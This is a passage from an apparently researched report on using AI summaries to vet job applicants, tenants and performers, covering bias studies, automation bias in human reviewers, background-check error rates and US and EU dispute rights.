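Errors about famous people are also easier to notice. When Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, the answer in the overview was that there were no credible reports of his death. A Daily Mail headline about the death appeared just below it. A landlord searching for an ordinary tenant is unlikely to see such an obvious contradiction.

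### What an applicant's name can change

Loaded wording is hard to measure because there is usually no correct version to compare it with. Nghiem and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the applicant's name. They created 1,073 artificial CVs covering 232 job titles and matched them with real job advertisements. They gave each applicant eight names in turn, typical of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women in the United States. Four models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) then wrote 982,656 summaries. Each summary was meant to have three factual sentences and a fourth about how well the applicant suited the job.

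On average, the names made almost no difference. Mean length differed between the groups by less than one word, and tone, scored from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), differed by about 0.01 at most. The factual sentences remained largely accurate whatever the name.

The differences appeared in the extremes of the fourth sentence. A model can write different texts from the same CV and name, so the researchers first measured this ordinary variation. They counted a change as large if it exceeded 95% of the differences between repeated runs. With Llama, Gemma and Qwen, a new name produced large changes more often than a second run with the same name did. GPT-4o-mini's changes stayed close to its ordinary variation.

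To estimate the effect on hiring, the researchers had Gemma and GPT-4o-mini play the recruiter and score each applicant from 1 to 10. They then took every pair of names for the same applicant and counted how often one name reached a cut-off of 6 while the other fell short. These are the results for summaries that Gemma had written:

| What the AI recruiter read | Decisions that changed with the name, GPT-4o-mini as recruiter | Decisions that changed with the name, Gemma as recruiter |
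|---|---|---|
| The CV | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| The whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Only the fourth sentence | 8.8% | 10.2% |

The whole summary was not clearly worse than the CV, since it led to fewer changed decisions with one AI recruiter and more with the other. The fourth sentence alone was worse than the CV with both recruiters, and it could still influence the score when the facts were included. In the tenth of cases where that sentence's wording varied most, 15.2% of applicants received scores at least two points apart depending on their name when the recruiter read the whole summary, compared with 7.2% when it read the CV.

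No group consistently gained or lost from the fourth sentence, but scores based directly on the CV favoured some groups on average. An audit that compares only group averages could therefore approve a tool that treats individual applicants arbitrarily. The sizes of these effects may not carry over to actual hiring, because the models were small and are now old, the CVs were artificial and no human recruiter took part.

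The study also suggests a simple test. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name led to a large change, running the same name again also led to one. An employer can therefore generate the summary twice and ignore the assessment if the two versions differ noticeably, without knowing the applicant's ethnicity. Asking the tool for facts only is even simpler.

Removing names may not be enough to prevent racial gaps in scores. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) had nine general-purpose models score about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs after software had removed the names. Depending on the model, the lowest-scoring racial group reached the pass mark at 64% to 81% of the rate of the highest-scoring group. The figure was 96% for Eightfold's Match Score, but the researchers work for Eightfold, which has an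 interest in that result. The gaps do not prove that the models were biased, because real applicants' experience may differ between groups.

### How accurate conventional checks are

A gatekeeper who gives up AI summaries will often go back to credit reports and criminal-record checks, which also contain many errors. In an FTC study published in December 2012, 1,001 consumers reviewed their credit reports with a researcher's help and disputed what looked wrong. For 21% of them, a credit bureau changed at least one report. For about 5%, the changes moved them into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan.

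Criminal-record checks did worse in a 2024 study by Sarah Lageson and Robert Stewart in the journal Criminology. They compared private background checks on 101 people with New Jersey criminal records against the state's official records. For 60% of participants, the checks that the FCRA regulates included at least one entry that the official record did not support, and for 90% they omitted at least one that it contained. The sample was small and came from one state. Most job applicants have no criminal record, so the 60% does not apply to them.

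Vendors' own figures look far better. RentGrow told the US District Court for the Western District of Texas that fewer than 2% of its screenings with this supplier's court records led to a correction after a dispute, but that counts only errors that tenants discovered and disputed. In McIntyre v. RentGrow, an earlier case that the court quotes, tenants had disputed about 2.3% of reports containing court records over two years. Of 2,953 disputes involving eviction records, 2,526 led to a correction, so the tenants who complained were usually right. Nobody knows how many others had an error and never found it.

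Conventional reports can also exaggerate a record by repeating it. The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (July 2026) alleges that RentGrow listed the same case several times as if each entry were a separate case. One report contained 15 charges. After the applicant said that none of the records were theirs, RentGrow removed all 15 and changed its result from refusal to acceptance. The FTC announced that RentGrow had agreed to pay $2.25 million, so no court tested the allegations. TransUnion and a subsidiary had earlier agreed to pay $15 million in an FTC and CFPB case over inaccurate and incomplete eviction records. An AI system could make a similar mistake if it found three articles about one trial and wrote that someone had "several convictions".

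No study appears to have compared AI summaries and conventional checks on the same people. The percentages above don't show which is more accurate, because some measure wrong answers, some measure people with at least one error and others measure complaints. A conventional report at least lists entries that someone can compare with the original records. It is most sensible to use an AI summary to find those records and to base the decision on the records themselves.

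### A claim-by-claim check

Suppose a charity is hiring a bookkeeper, and its AI tool produces this summary of an applicant: "Helen Marsh managed the finances of a Leeds housing charity from 2016 to 2021. She lost her job after stealing £8,000, and police charged her with fraud. Former colleagues found her evasive."

The checker has already confirmed that the sources are about this Helen Marsh. Next, the checker splits the three sentences into claims small enough to be true or false on their own, and opens the source for each.

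| Claim | What the checker finds | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| She managed the charity's finances | Annual reports list her as finance officer, under a finance manager | Correct the job title |
| She worked there from 2016 to 2021 | The annual reports and her CV agree | Keep |
| She lost her job | A news story from June 2021 mentions only that she had left | Drop |
| She stole £8,000 | In the same story, a prosecutor alleges it at a first hearing | Change to an allegation |
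| Police charged her with fraud | The story confirms it; a later one, not linked in the summary, reports her acquittal in November 2022 | Add the outcome and date |
| Former colleagues found her evasive | The link leads to an anonymous post that does not name her | Drop |

The splitting matters most in the second sentence, where the news story supports only the charge. The story also contains her name and the sum, so a hurried reader could easily conclude that it supports the whole sentence.

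The summary did not link to the story about the acquittal, so opening its links would not have revealed it. The checker has to search for it using Helen Marsh's name, the court and words such as "acquitted", "dismissed" and "appeal". If that fails, the court office may be able to help, especially if the checker has a case number. Marsh may also have the papers, as Grant did. If nobody can find the outcome, the checker should record "charged June 2021, outcome unknown", never a conviction.

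Dropping the remark about her colleagues is reasonable even when the job involves other people's money, because no identifiable person has made the accusation and "evasive" could mean only that she declined to discuss a pending trial. An employer who is worried about her character can ask a named referee.

That leaves five years as a finance officer and a charge that ended in an acquittal. Her experience is relevant to the job. The charge is harder to judge, because criminal courts require strong proof and an acquittal does not establish that she didn't take the money. But the charity has no evidence of its own and knows only that someone once accused her, so it would be fair to leave the charge out of the note for the decision-maker. A conviction for stealing from an employer would have been highly relevant to hiring a bookkeeper, but much less relevant to booking a musician for a concert.

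Such a check might take half an hour, most of it spent looking for the outcome. That is too long to spend on each of 300 applicants, but the charity can choose its finalists from their applications and check only the claims that might make it reject one of them.

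## What a human reviewer catches and misses

The check on Helen Marsh worked because somebody opened the sources and searched for an outcome that the summary had left out. Experiments suggest that reviewers often don't do this, though a gatekeeper who appoints someone to approve AI summaries may assume they will. The experiments also suggest that an AI system's output can influence reviewers even when they have a low opinion of it.

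### Acting on a wrong output, or on its silence

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes a definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who say automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as the Sipekne'katik council did when it cancelled Ashley MacIsaac's concert. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not point it out. Seattle Worldcon's vetting team concentrated on checking damaging results, so it guarded mainly against commission errors.

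False claims in a summary mostly hurt the person being vetted, while omissions more often hurt the gatekeeper or the people the gatekeeper is supposed to protect. A summary that reports a charge but not the acquittal can cause both kinds of harm, because the reader believes the accusation and never looks for the outcome.

Much of the early research came from aviation. *Black Box Warning* quotes Linda Skitka and colleagues' conclusion that automated cues seem to make people less likely to seek other information or think hard about what they have. *Check the box!* reports that in flight simulations, making people responsible for their accuracy or overall performance reduced this bias, as did warning them about it and urging them to verify the system. Working in a crew did not help. A second signature on a rejection may therefore add little if both people have read the same summary.

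### Experience, effort and training

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes one of the clearest experiments, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

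An aid can even hurt the best reviewers' performance the most. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a study of software that marks possible cancers on scans. The software raised the share of cancers found by 1.6 percentage points among the least discerning readers, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six most discerning. An employer who measures only a screening tool's average effect could miss a similar drop among its best reviewers.

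These aids gave ratings or marks, whereas an AI summary is written in confident prose. A randomised trial mentioned in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* found that physicians also followed a language model when it was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent text makes the bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. Labelling the text as AI-written may not help much. In another experiment, cited in *Source-Dependent Deference*, people did worse with inaccurate advice whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human.

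The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. Many approval screens make it more work to overrule the AI than to agree with it. For example, a recruiter may be able to accept a rejection with one click but have to write a paragraph to overrule it.

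It is less clear how much training helps. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's advice. The cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%, but the cadets had no similar advantage in accepting correct advice. Cadets also differ from the public in many ways besides training, and the study did not test omission errors.

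### Choosing candidates with a biased system

*No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 University of Washington study by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, is the experiment closest to a recruiter's work. In it, 528 people in the United States chose job candidates. The participants came from an online panel, and few were likely to be professional recruiters. In each trial, they had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates, two white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men, had CVs of similar quality. The fifth lacked the qualifications.

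Each participant first chose without AI. In three further trials they saw simulated AI recommendations that treated the racial groups equally, favoured one moderately or favoured it completely. The researchers based the moderate bias on how real language models had ranked CVs. These are the results for high-status jobs:

| AI recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Chance that a participant picked mostly white candidates |
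|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Equal | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Completely for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately for non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Completely for non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

A participant who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick three of the remaining four, and so was deciding whom to leave out. The 90% is the share of these decisions in which the person left out was from the group the AI disfavoured. Because the four were about equally good, following the AI had no obvious downside. The experiment is strong evidence that a recommendation can settle a close decision, but it doesn't establish that people would pass over a clearly better candidate.

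Some participants were not reading closely. In 345 of 2,300 trials, they chose the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended. The researchers discarded those trials and another 429 because of an error in the recommendations, which left 1,526.

A low opinion of the AI gave participants limited protection against its bias. Among those who rated its recommendations as poor, a complete bias against white candidates for high-status jobs still lowered the chance of picking mostly white candidates by about 45 percentage points. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson said that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases". Participants may have accepted even obvious bias, since they mostly followed the AI when it recommended only the two white candidates.

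The researchers also gave some participants a test of unconscious racial associations before the task. Choices that ran against racial stereotypes then appeared to rise by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

Professionals followed AI much less closely in a 2024 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 people who worked in HR or banking in Italy and Germany. Each compared 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

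The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed addition task and played a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. The researchers paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done. One group chose without AI. Another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

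Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

The generic AI still changed whom professionals chose. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. This is compatible with the 55%, because a reviewer who usually ignores the AI but sometimes follows it will reproduce part of its bias over many decisions. The warning did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

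The two studies' results may differ so much because Wilson and colleagues' participants had little time and no financial stake in their choices, while the professionals could earn more by choosing well. Both studies measured how far people rely on a recommendation. Neither gave people a false statement to detect or a source to open, so the results don't show whether a letting agent would notice that a conviction belongs to someone else with the same name.

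### Reading the summary first

Recent experiments with written summaries suggest that reading order matters. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people in the United States to rate four products on Amazon, including a camera and a dog lead. Participants first rated each product from its description. They rated it again after reading an AI summary of customer reviews and again after reading four actual reviews, with half reading the reviews first. The researchers edited Amazon's own summaries to make a positive and a negative version of each.

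The study's statistical model implies that, for a product with an average earlier rating, a negative summary lowered attitudes by about 1.5 points on a five-point scale when people read it first, and by about 0.6 when they had already read the reviews. A positive summary raised attitudes by about 0.3 points when read first and 0.2 when read after the reviews. Part of the difference between negative and positive summaries may be a ceiling effect, since a product that people already like has more room to fall than to rise. The same may be true of job applicants who have sent in a good CV.

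The reviews influenced people about equally whether they appeared before or after the summary, and could overturn an impression the summary had created. That is encouraging for anyone who wants human reviewers to read original sources, although participants here already had the reviews on screen and didn't have to look for them. Participants also underestimated the summaries' influence. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it changed their ratings more than the reviews did in about 27% to 28%.

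The effect extends beyond shopping. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about disputed health issues. AI summaries moved attitudes modestly towards the position they presented, by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with pages that had no summary. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle, but placement made no clear difference to what people intended to do. Summaries about harms were not significantly more persuasive than those about benefits, so it is unclear whether negative summaries are generally more persuasive.

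It therefore makes sense for a recruiter to read the application and write down a provisional view before opening the AI summary. This is harder for a booker who uses the summary to find the sources. One solution is for a colleague to run the search and pass on the original pages without the summary.

### Who opens the sources

The best evidence on clicks comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which tracked the browsing of 900 consenting US adults in March 2025. Of their 68,879 different Google searches, 18% produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a source in the overview in 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits when there was an overview, compared with 15% when there wasn't. They ended their browsing session in 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

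Questions and long searches produce more overviews, and they might lead to fewer clicks even without them. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) later reanalysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, adjusting for the type of search and each person's habits. The differences remained, though an observational study cannot prove that the overviews caused them.

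The 1% may be slightly too low, because Pew counted clicks on only the first three sources. Pew also repeated the searches in April to see what each page contained, and some overviews could have changed by then. Someone who left Google and went straight to a court's website would not count as having clicked. Overviews may also be uncommon when vetting someone by a bare name, which is usually one or two words long. Only 8% of searches that short produced an overview in 2025, though Google may show overviews for more of them now.

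Someone who doesn't click a link may believe the overview, but they may also have known the answer already, lost interest or thought the text was nonsense. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) separates trust, an attitude towards an AI system, from reliance, which is accepting or rejecting its output. Clicks don't directly measure either. A booker who cancels a concert without opening a link has relied on the overview even if they doubted it. People can also open a link without checking the overview against it. The experiments by Wang and Xu are better evidence of belief because they measured opinions before and after a summary or compared them with a control group.

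People may do little checking even when asked to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students clicked on references no more than about 12% of the time for any chatbot, and mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. The group was tiny, and many people would see little reason to check an answer about why leaves change colour. Reviewers ought to check an accusation against a job applicant more carefully, but no comparable study appears to have measured whether they do.

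*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test with AI-drafted briefs that illustrates why opening the source matters. In all 20 reviews where the reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, the reviewer corrected it. All 16 errors that got through were in reviews where the reviewer had not looked. When reviewers were told that the drafter's error rate was 3%, although it was really 30%, they looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews. When they were told the true rate, they looked up something in every review. The results may be less clear-cut for people who screen applicants, but a vendor that advertises 99% accuracy could easily discourage the checking that would reveal its mistakes.

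Google has argued in court that users can check the links for themselves. The Regional Court of Munich rejected that defence when it granted a preliminary injunction over false AI Overviews, according to The Next Web's *A German court says Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*.

### Does requiring a reviewer make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents that called for a person to oversee an algorithm, and found that most research contradicts their shared assumption that people can do this reliably. He argues that the requirement then makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt, and lets the agency and the vendor blame the employee who approved its output.

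The same could happen in a letting office. A company buys tenant scores and has a junior agent confirm each refusal. When a tenant complains, the company replies that a member of staff made the decision, although the agent had two minutes to review the refusal and could not see the court records.

Green proposes that an agency justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before using it. He does not want to remove people and let algorithms decide. Private landlords and employers have no public body to approve their plans, but before buying they can still ask a vendor for evidence that the oversight works.

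The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* offers some evidence that people can catch AI errors, citing child welfare staff who corrected an algorithm's mistaken advice and people who easily spotted invented facts in chatbots' answers. But it also reports an experiment in which people did not learn over several rounds to disregard poor recommendations, even when they were told how the algorithm worked. It calls for oversight to be tested before anyone relies on it, which is close to what Green demands.

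Wilson and colleagues' results support Green's doubts about reviewers. Their Brookings article, *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, argues that rules requiring a human in the loop are inadequate. The Joint Research Centre's results are more mixed. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that oversight alone is insufficient and may perpetuate discrimination. However, the experiment had no group in which the AI decided alone. Since the professionals followed the generic AI so loosely, they may well have diluted its bias without removing it.

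Having a human reviewer probably matters less than what that reviewer can see. Human review is a reasonable safeguard against a summary that confuses two people or omits an acquittal, provided that the reviewer opens the records. For example, a recruiter who has the court record and the application form can see that the birth dates differ. Human review is a poor safeguard against statistical bias, because a recruiter with five CVs and a recommendation cannot tell that a system favours white men across thousands of applications. Only a test on many cases will reveal that bias.

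None of these experiments tested whether organisations shift blame to reviewers, so that part of Green's case rests on reasoning and examples. It still raises a problem for one of the remedies from aviation, which is to hold reviewers responsible for accuracy. Doing so may make them more careful, but it is unfair to those who have neither the time nor the power to correct an error.

### The marks of real review

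*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists conditions for effective human review of software that AI systems build and test, with a way to measure each one. Most also apply to vetting people. The checklist below adapts them and adds what an auditor could look for in the records.

| Mark of real review | What the reviewer needs | Warning sign in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the sources | The original pages or records, and the subject's identifying details | Adverse decisions with no source opened |
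| Time per case | As long as a competent person takes to check the claims | Decisions seconds apart, or whole batches approved together |
| Authority to overrule | Power to change the result or pause the case without penalty | Managers routinely reverse overrulings, or only overrulings need a written reason |
| Judgment recorded first | A provisional view, saved before the AI output appears | No such view, or the same wording in every case |
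| Measured rate of overruling | Regular comparison with the AI's actual error rate | Overruling far below the error rate |

To check these marks, an auditor needs a log of when the reviewer opened the case, saw the AI output, opened each source and made the decision. The log should also record the reviewer's provisional view, the final decision and the reasons for it. The auditor should review adverse decisions separately, because many easy approvals can hide a few careless refusals.

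A rate of overruling means little until the auditor knows how often the AI is wrong. Someone can find out by checking a random sample of outputs against the sources without knowing what the reviewer decided. The expected rate of overruling is then:

R = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Suppose a sample shows that 10% of outputs are wrong, but reviewers overrule only 1% of all outputs. Even if every overruling was right, they caught at most a tenth of the errors. Overruling 10% of outputs would not prove that the review was good, because the reviewers might have overruled correct outputs and missed wrong ones.

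A reviewer who has handled only a few cases and never overruled the AI may have done the job perfectly. If 2% of outputs are wrong, there is about a 45% chance that 40 cases contain no errors.

The log should also distinguish changes to an output's wording from changes to its decision. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording how people work with AI agents, makes this distinction. Without it, a reviewer who only corrected the spelling in forty rejection notes could appear very active. Where the reviewer saved a provisional view, the auditor can also count how often they abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one.

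Test cases can fill gaps in the log. An employer can slip in an invented applicant whose summary includes a namesake's conviction, though the source record shows a different birth date. To test for omissions, another summary can look clean but leave out something serious in the supplied records. The results may overstate how well reviewers do, since *Counting the Bandages* cites evidence that planted errors can make detection look better than it is.

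Reviewers who know that someone is counting their clicks may open every source without reading any. The auditor should so pick a few refusals and ask the reviewer which details in the source matched the person being vetted. A small promoter without logging software can prepare for the same question by keeping a dated note of each page they opened and who it described.

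## Telling the person and hearing the reply before deciding

A reviewer who has opened the sources may still not know whose conviction a record describes or how a case ended. The person being vetted usually knows, and asking them takes less time than another search. Ashley MacIsaac could have denied the claim about him in one phone call, and anyone who then reread the articles would probably have noticed that they were about someone else.

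A denial often comes with details that someone can check. An innocent applicant can usually supply a birth date, a middle name or a case number, so the reviewer has one comparison to make instead of an open-ended search. The denial itself isn't proof, since guilty people also deny things.

### The steps for jobs in the United States

If an employer uses a report that the FCRA covers, the applicant gets a chance to reply before the decision. The steps come in this order:

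1. Before rejecting the applicant, the employer sends them a copy of the report and a written summary of their rights. This applies even if the report is only part of the reason.
2. The employer waits. The U.S. Code sets no number of days, but National Law Review's *Check on the Checking* (2026) advises that five business days are generally enough.
3. If the employer still wants to reject the applicant, it gives a final notice. This names the agency that supplied the report, explains that the agency did not make the decision, and tells the applicant about the right to dispute the report and to request a free copy within 60 days.
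4. The applicant disputes the error with the agency. They can do this as soon as they see the report, without waiting for the final notice.
5. The agency reinvestigates free of charge within 30 days, or up to 45 if the applicant sends more relevant information during that time. It must correct or delete anything that is wrong, incomplete or impossible to verify.

For some transport jobs with remote applications, the employer can instead notify the applicant up to three business days after the rejection.

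An employer can wait five business days in the second step and fill the post while the agency still has about three weeks left for its investigation in the fifth. These rules don't require the employer to keep the job open, so an employer that receives a specific, plausible reply should do its own check, which may take only a call to the court.

After a correction, the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* lets the applicant have the agency notify any employer that received the report in the past two years, or anyone who received it for another purpose in the past six months. The agency must also have reasonable procedures to stop the deleted information from reappearing.

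A reseller, which repackages other agencies' data, instead has five business days to decide whether it caused the error. If it did, it must correct or delete the information within 20 days of receiving the dispute. Otherwise it passes the dispute to the agency that supplied the data. If a start-up's language model turned a dismissed charge into a conviction, the start-up would have to fix the error itself.

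Under the U.S. Code's *Public record information for employment purposes*, agencies that report damaging public records to employers must also either tell the applicant at the time and name the recipient, or keep strict procedures to ensure that the records are complete and up to date. Tenants have no equivalent protection.

### What landlords must do

A landlord has to notify the applicant only after refusing them. The FTC says landlords may give the notice by phone, though it recommends writing. The notice must identify the agency that supplied the report and explain the applicant's rights to get a free copy and dispute errors, but it doesn't have to include the report or mention the accusation. So an applicant can learn that a company's report counted against them without learning that it described them as a burglar.

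Landlords must also give this notice when they offer worse terms because of a report, such as double the usual deposit, and even when the report played only a small part in the decision.

In this invented example, Thomas Bell applies for a flat in the United States. The letting company's screening vendor buys court records from a data supplier, keeps them in its own database and uses a language model to summarise them. The summary attributes another Thomas Bell's burglary conviction to the applicant.

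| Date in 2026 | What happens | The flat |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 March | Bell applies and the letting company orders a report | Available |
| Tuesday 3 March | The company refuses Bell and gives him the required notice by phone | Available |
| Wednesday 4 March | Another applicant signs the lease | **Lost** |
| Monday 9 March | Bell receives his free copy, sees the conviction and disputes it with a copy of his driving licence | Let |
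| Friday 13 March | Last day for the vendor to tell its data supplier about the dispute | Let |
| Tuesday 7 April | Last day for the vendor to finish its reinvestigation, if Bell sends nothing more | Let |
| Tuesday 14 April | Last day for the vendor to send Bell the result | Let |

The letting company and the vendor followed every step for notices and disputes, but the result of a dispute could arrive 41 days after Bell lost the flat. The vendor may have breached its separate duty of accuracy when it matched the record to him, but suing over that would not get him the flat either.

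The best opportunity to check the burglary record was the phone call on 3 March. If the agent had mentioned the burglary and held the flat for a day, Bell could have sent his licence and the agent could have compared the birth date on it with the one in the court record. A faster reinvestigation would not have helped, because Bell saw the report only after someone else had signed the lease.

### Whether disputes work

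Richard Williams lost two jobs even though he won two disputes over background reports. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Denying Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law*, he applied to the retailer Rent-A-Center in 2012, and the screening company First Advantage reported that he had a conviction for selling cocaine. The conviction belonged to Ricky Williams, who had the same birth date. First Advantage removed it after comparing the height in the court records, 6'2", with the 5'10" on Richard Williams's driving licence, but by then Rent-A-Center had hired someone else.

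A year later First Advantage told another employer, Winn-Dixie, that Richard Williams had committed burglary and aggravated battery on a pregnant woman, which were also Ricky Williams's crimes. Richard Williams won his dispute, but he had lost that job too, and it took him about five months to get another at Winn-Dixie. First Advantage had blocked the cocaine record from reappearing in his reports, but not the other man's remaining records, when it needed to record that the two were different people. A jury awarded him $250,000 in compensation and $3.3 million in punitive damages. An appeals court later cut the punitive damages to $1 million.

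The company's own figures, like RentGrow's, suggest that people who dispute a report are usually right. It prepared about 3.55 million reports containing public records between 2010 and 2013. People disputed 17,431 of them, and the company revised 14,346 (82%) of those disputed reports. In most of the revised reports, the complaint was that a record belonged to someone else.

A dispute can also fail when the error is easy to check. In *Uber Driver Wins $680K Over False License Status Report*, Chakraborty describes the case of Tamia Cornelius, a full-time Uber driver in Alaska. In May 2024 the screening company SambaSafety twice reported to Uber that her standard driving licence was "Withdrawn", and Uber suspended her. She said that only her commercial licence, which she didn't need for Uber, was inactive.

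Cornelius disputed the report on 28 May and enclosed updated records from the licensing authority. On 7 June SambaSafety replied that she had not sent enough information. She contacted the company again, and on 10 June it told her that it was not permitted to rerun her record. SambaSafety later argued in court that its reports had been accurate at the time.

In February 2026 a federal jury found that SambaSafety had been negligent in preparing the reports and had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate her disputes. It awarded her $680,000. The Consumer Justice Law Firm (2026), which represented her, says the award included compensation for the time and money she spent challenging the errors. SambaSafety may have grounds to challenge $200,000 of the punitive damages, because the jury awarded that amount for the negligent violation and the FCRA allows punitive damages only for wilful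 ones. No ruling on such a challenge appears to have been published.

The 38 consumer and advocacy groups opposing changes to the FCRA write that SambaSafety never contacted the licensing authority and that Cornelius lost 13 months of income. Their letter relies on her complaint for both facts. One of the bills they oppose would abolish punitive damages under the FCRA. Without those damages, she would have received $80,000.

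### What 5.8 million complaints mean

The CFPB received about 5.8 million complaints about credit or consumer reporting in 2025, 88% of all complaints it received that year (*Consumer Response Annual Report*, 2026). About 5.1 million concerned the three national credit bureaus. Fewer people complained than these totals suggest, because one submission can produce complaints against up to four companies and some people complain repeatedly.

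Credit bureaus have long blamed credit repair companies, which charge people to challenge unfavourable entries, including accurate ones. The CFPB now gives a similar explanation and also mentions financial advice on social media and AI tools. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints on all subjects because they suspected fraud, roughly 8% of those the CFPB sent them. One credit bureau made more than 90% of these returns, so the total may reflect that bureau's practices more than how common fraud is.

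Companies closed 40% of the credit and consumer reporting complaints with a correction or other non-monetary relief, and 51% with only an explanation. The rate of relief suggests that many complaints had some basis, although a company may sometimes delete a correct entry because that costs less than verifying it.

It is also unclear how many people had tried the dispute process before complaining. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), around 90% of people who complained about a national bureau said they had. Experian confirmed a prior dispute about as often, but Equifax confirmed one in only about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. Either many people complained without a prior dispute, or some bureaus do not recognise disputes that people have made.

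PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* reports that the CFPB has since changed its complaint process, partly to prevent abuse. A consumer advocate quoted by Americans for Financial Reform objects that the law that created the agency does not require people to contact a credit bureau before complaining.

### When the agency simply asks the source

The 38 groups also argue that credit bureaus accept whatever the source of the disputed information tells them, "like a judge who always rules for the defendant". Many people who complained to the CFPB made the same criticism. The criticism comes from campaigners and dissatisfied consumers, but SambaSafety's replies to Cornelius show that an agency may do even less.

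Asking the source is particularly unhelpful when a vendor has confused two people. If Bell's vendor asks its data supplier whether a Thomas Bell has a burglary conviction, the supplier will correctly say yes. The vendor needs to ask for the convicted man's birth date. If the language model invented the conviction, the vendor has no source to ask.

Sources, too, have only a limited duty to investigate. In July 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned a $500,000 verdict against a debt collector. A man had told the collector that a rental debt resulted from identity theft, but the court held that his dispute was not "objectively and readily verifiable", according to Orrick's *Tenth Circuit reverses FCRA verdict, holds identity-theft dispute not objectively verifiable* (2026). The ruling concerned the collector's duty, not a reporting agency's, but anyone disputing a false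 summary still has good reason to send evidence a clerk can check, such as a birth date that differs from the one in the court record.

### Access, explanation and correction in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, applies whether or not a vendor counts as a consumer reporting agency. It lets people in the EU ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them and any available information about where the data came from, and have false data corrected. The company normally has one month to respond, or up to three for complex requests. British law gives similar rights. But people have to know which company to ask, and most flats will be let to someone else before a month is up.

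When a company makes an automated decision with serious effects, the person can also ask how the company reached it. In February 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on an Austrian case in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*.

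The court held that the explanation must let the person "understand and challenge the automated decision" (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. It doesn't have to hand over its algorithm, and a complicated formula alone would not be enough. If the company claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

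A useful explanation of an AI summary would identify the facts that lowered the score and the details that linked them to the applicant. An explanation such as "We found a burglary conviction under your name and did not compare birth dates" would help Bell, but "Our model considers many factors" would not.

### The Holmen complaint

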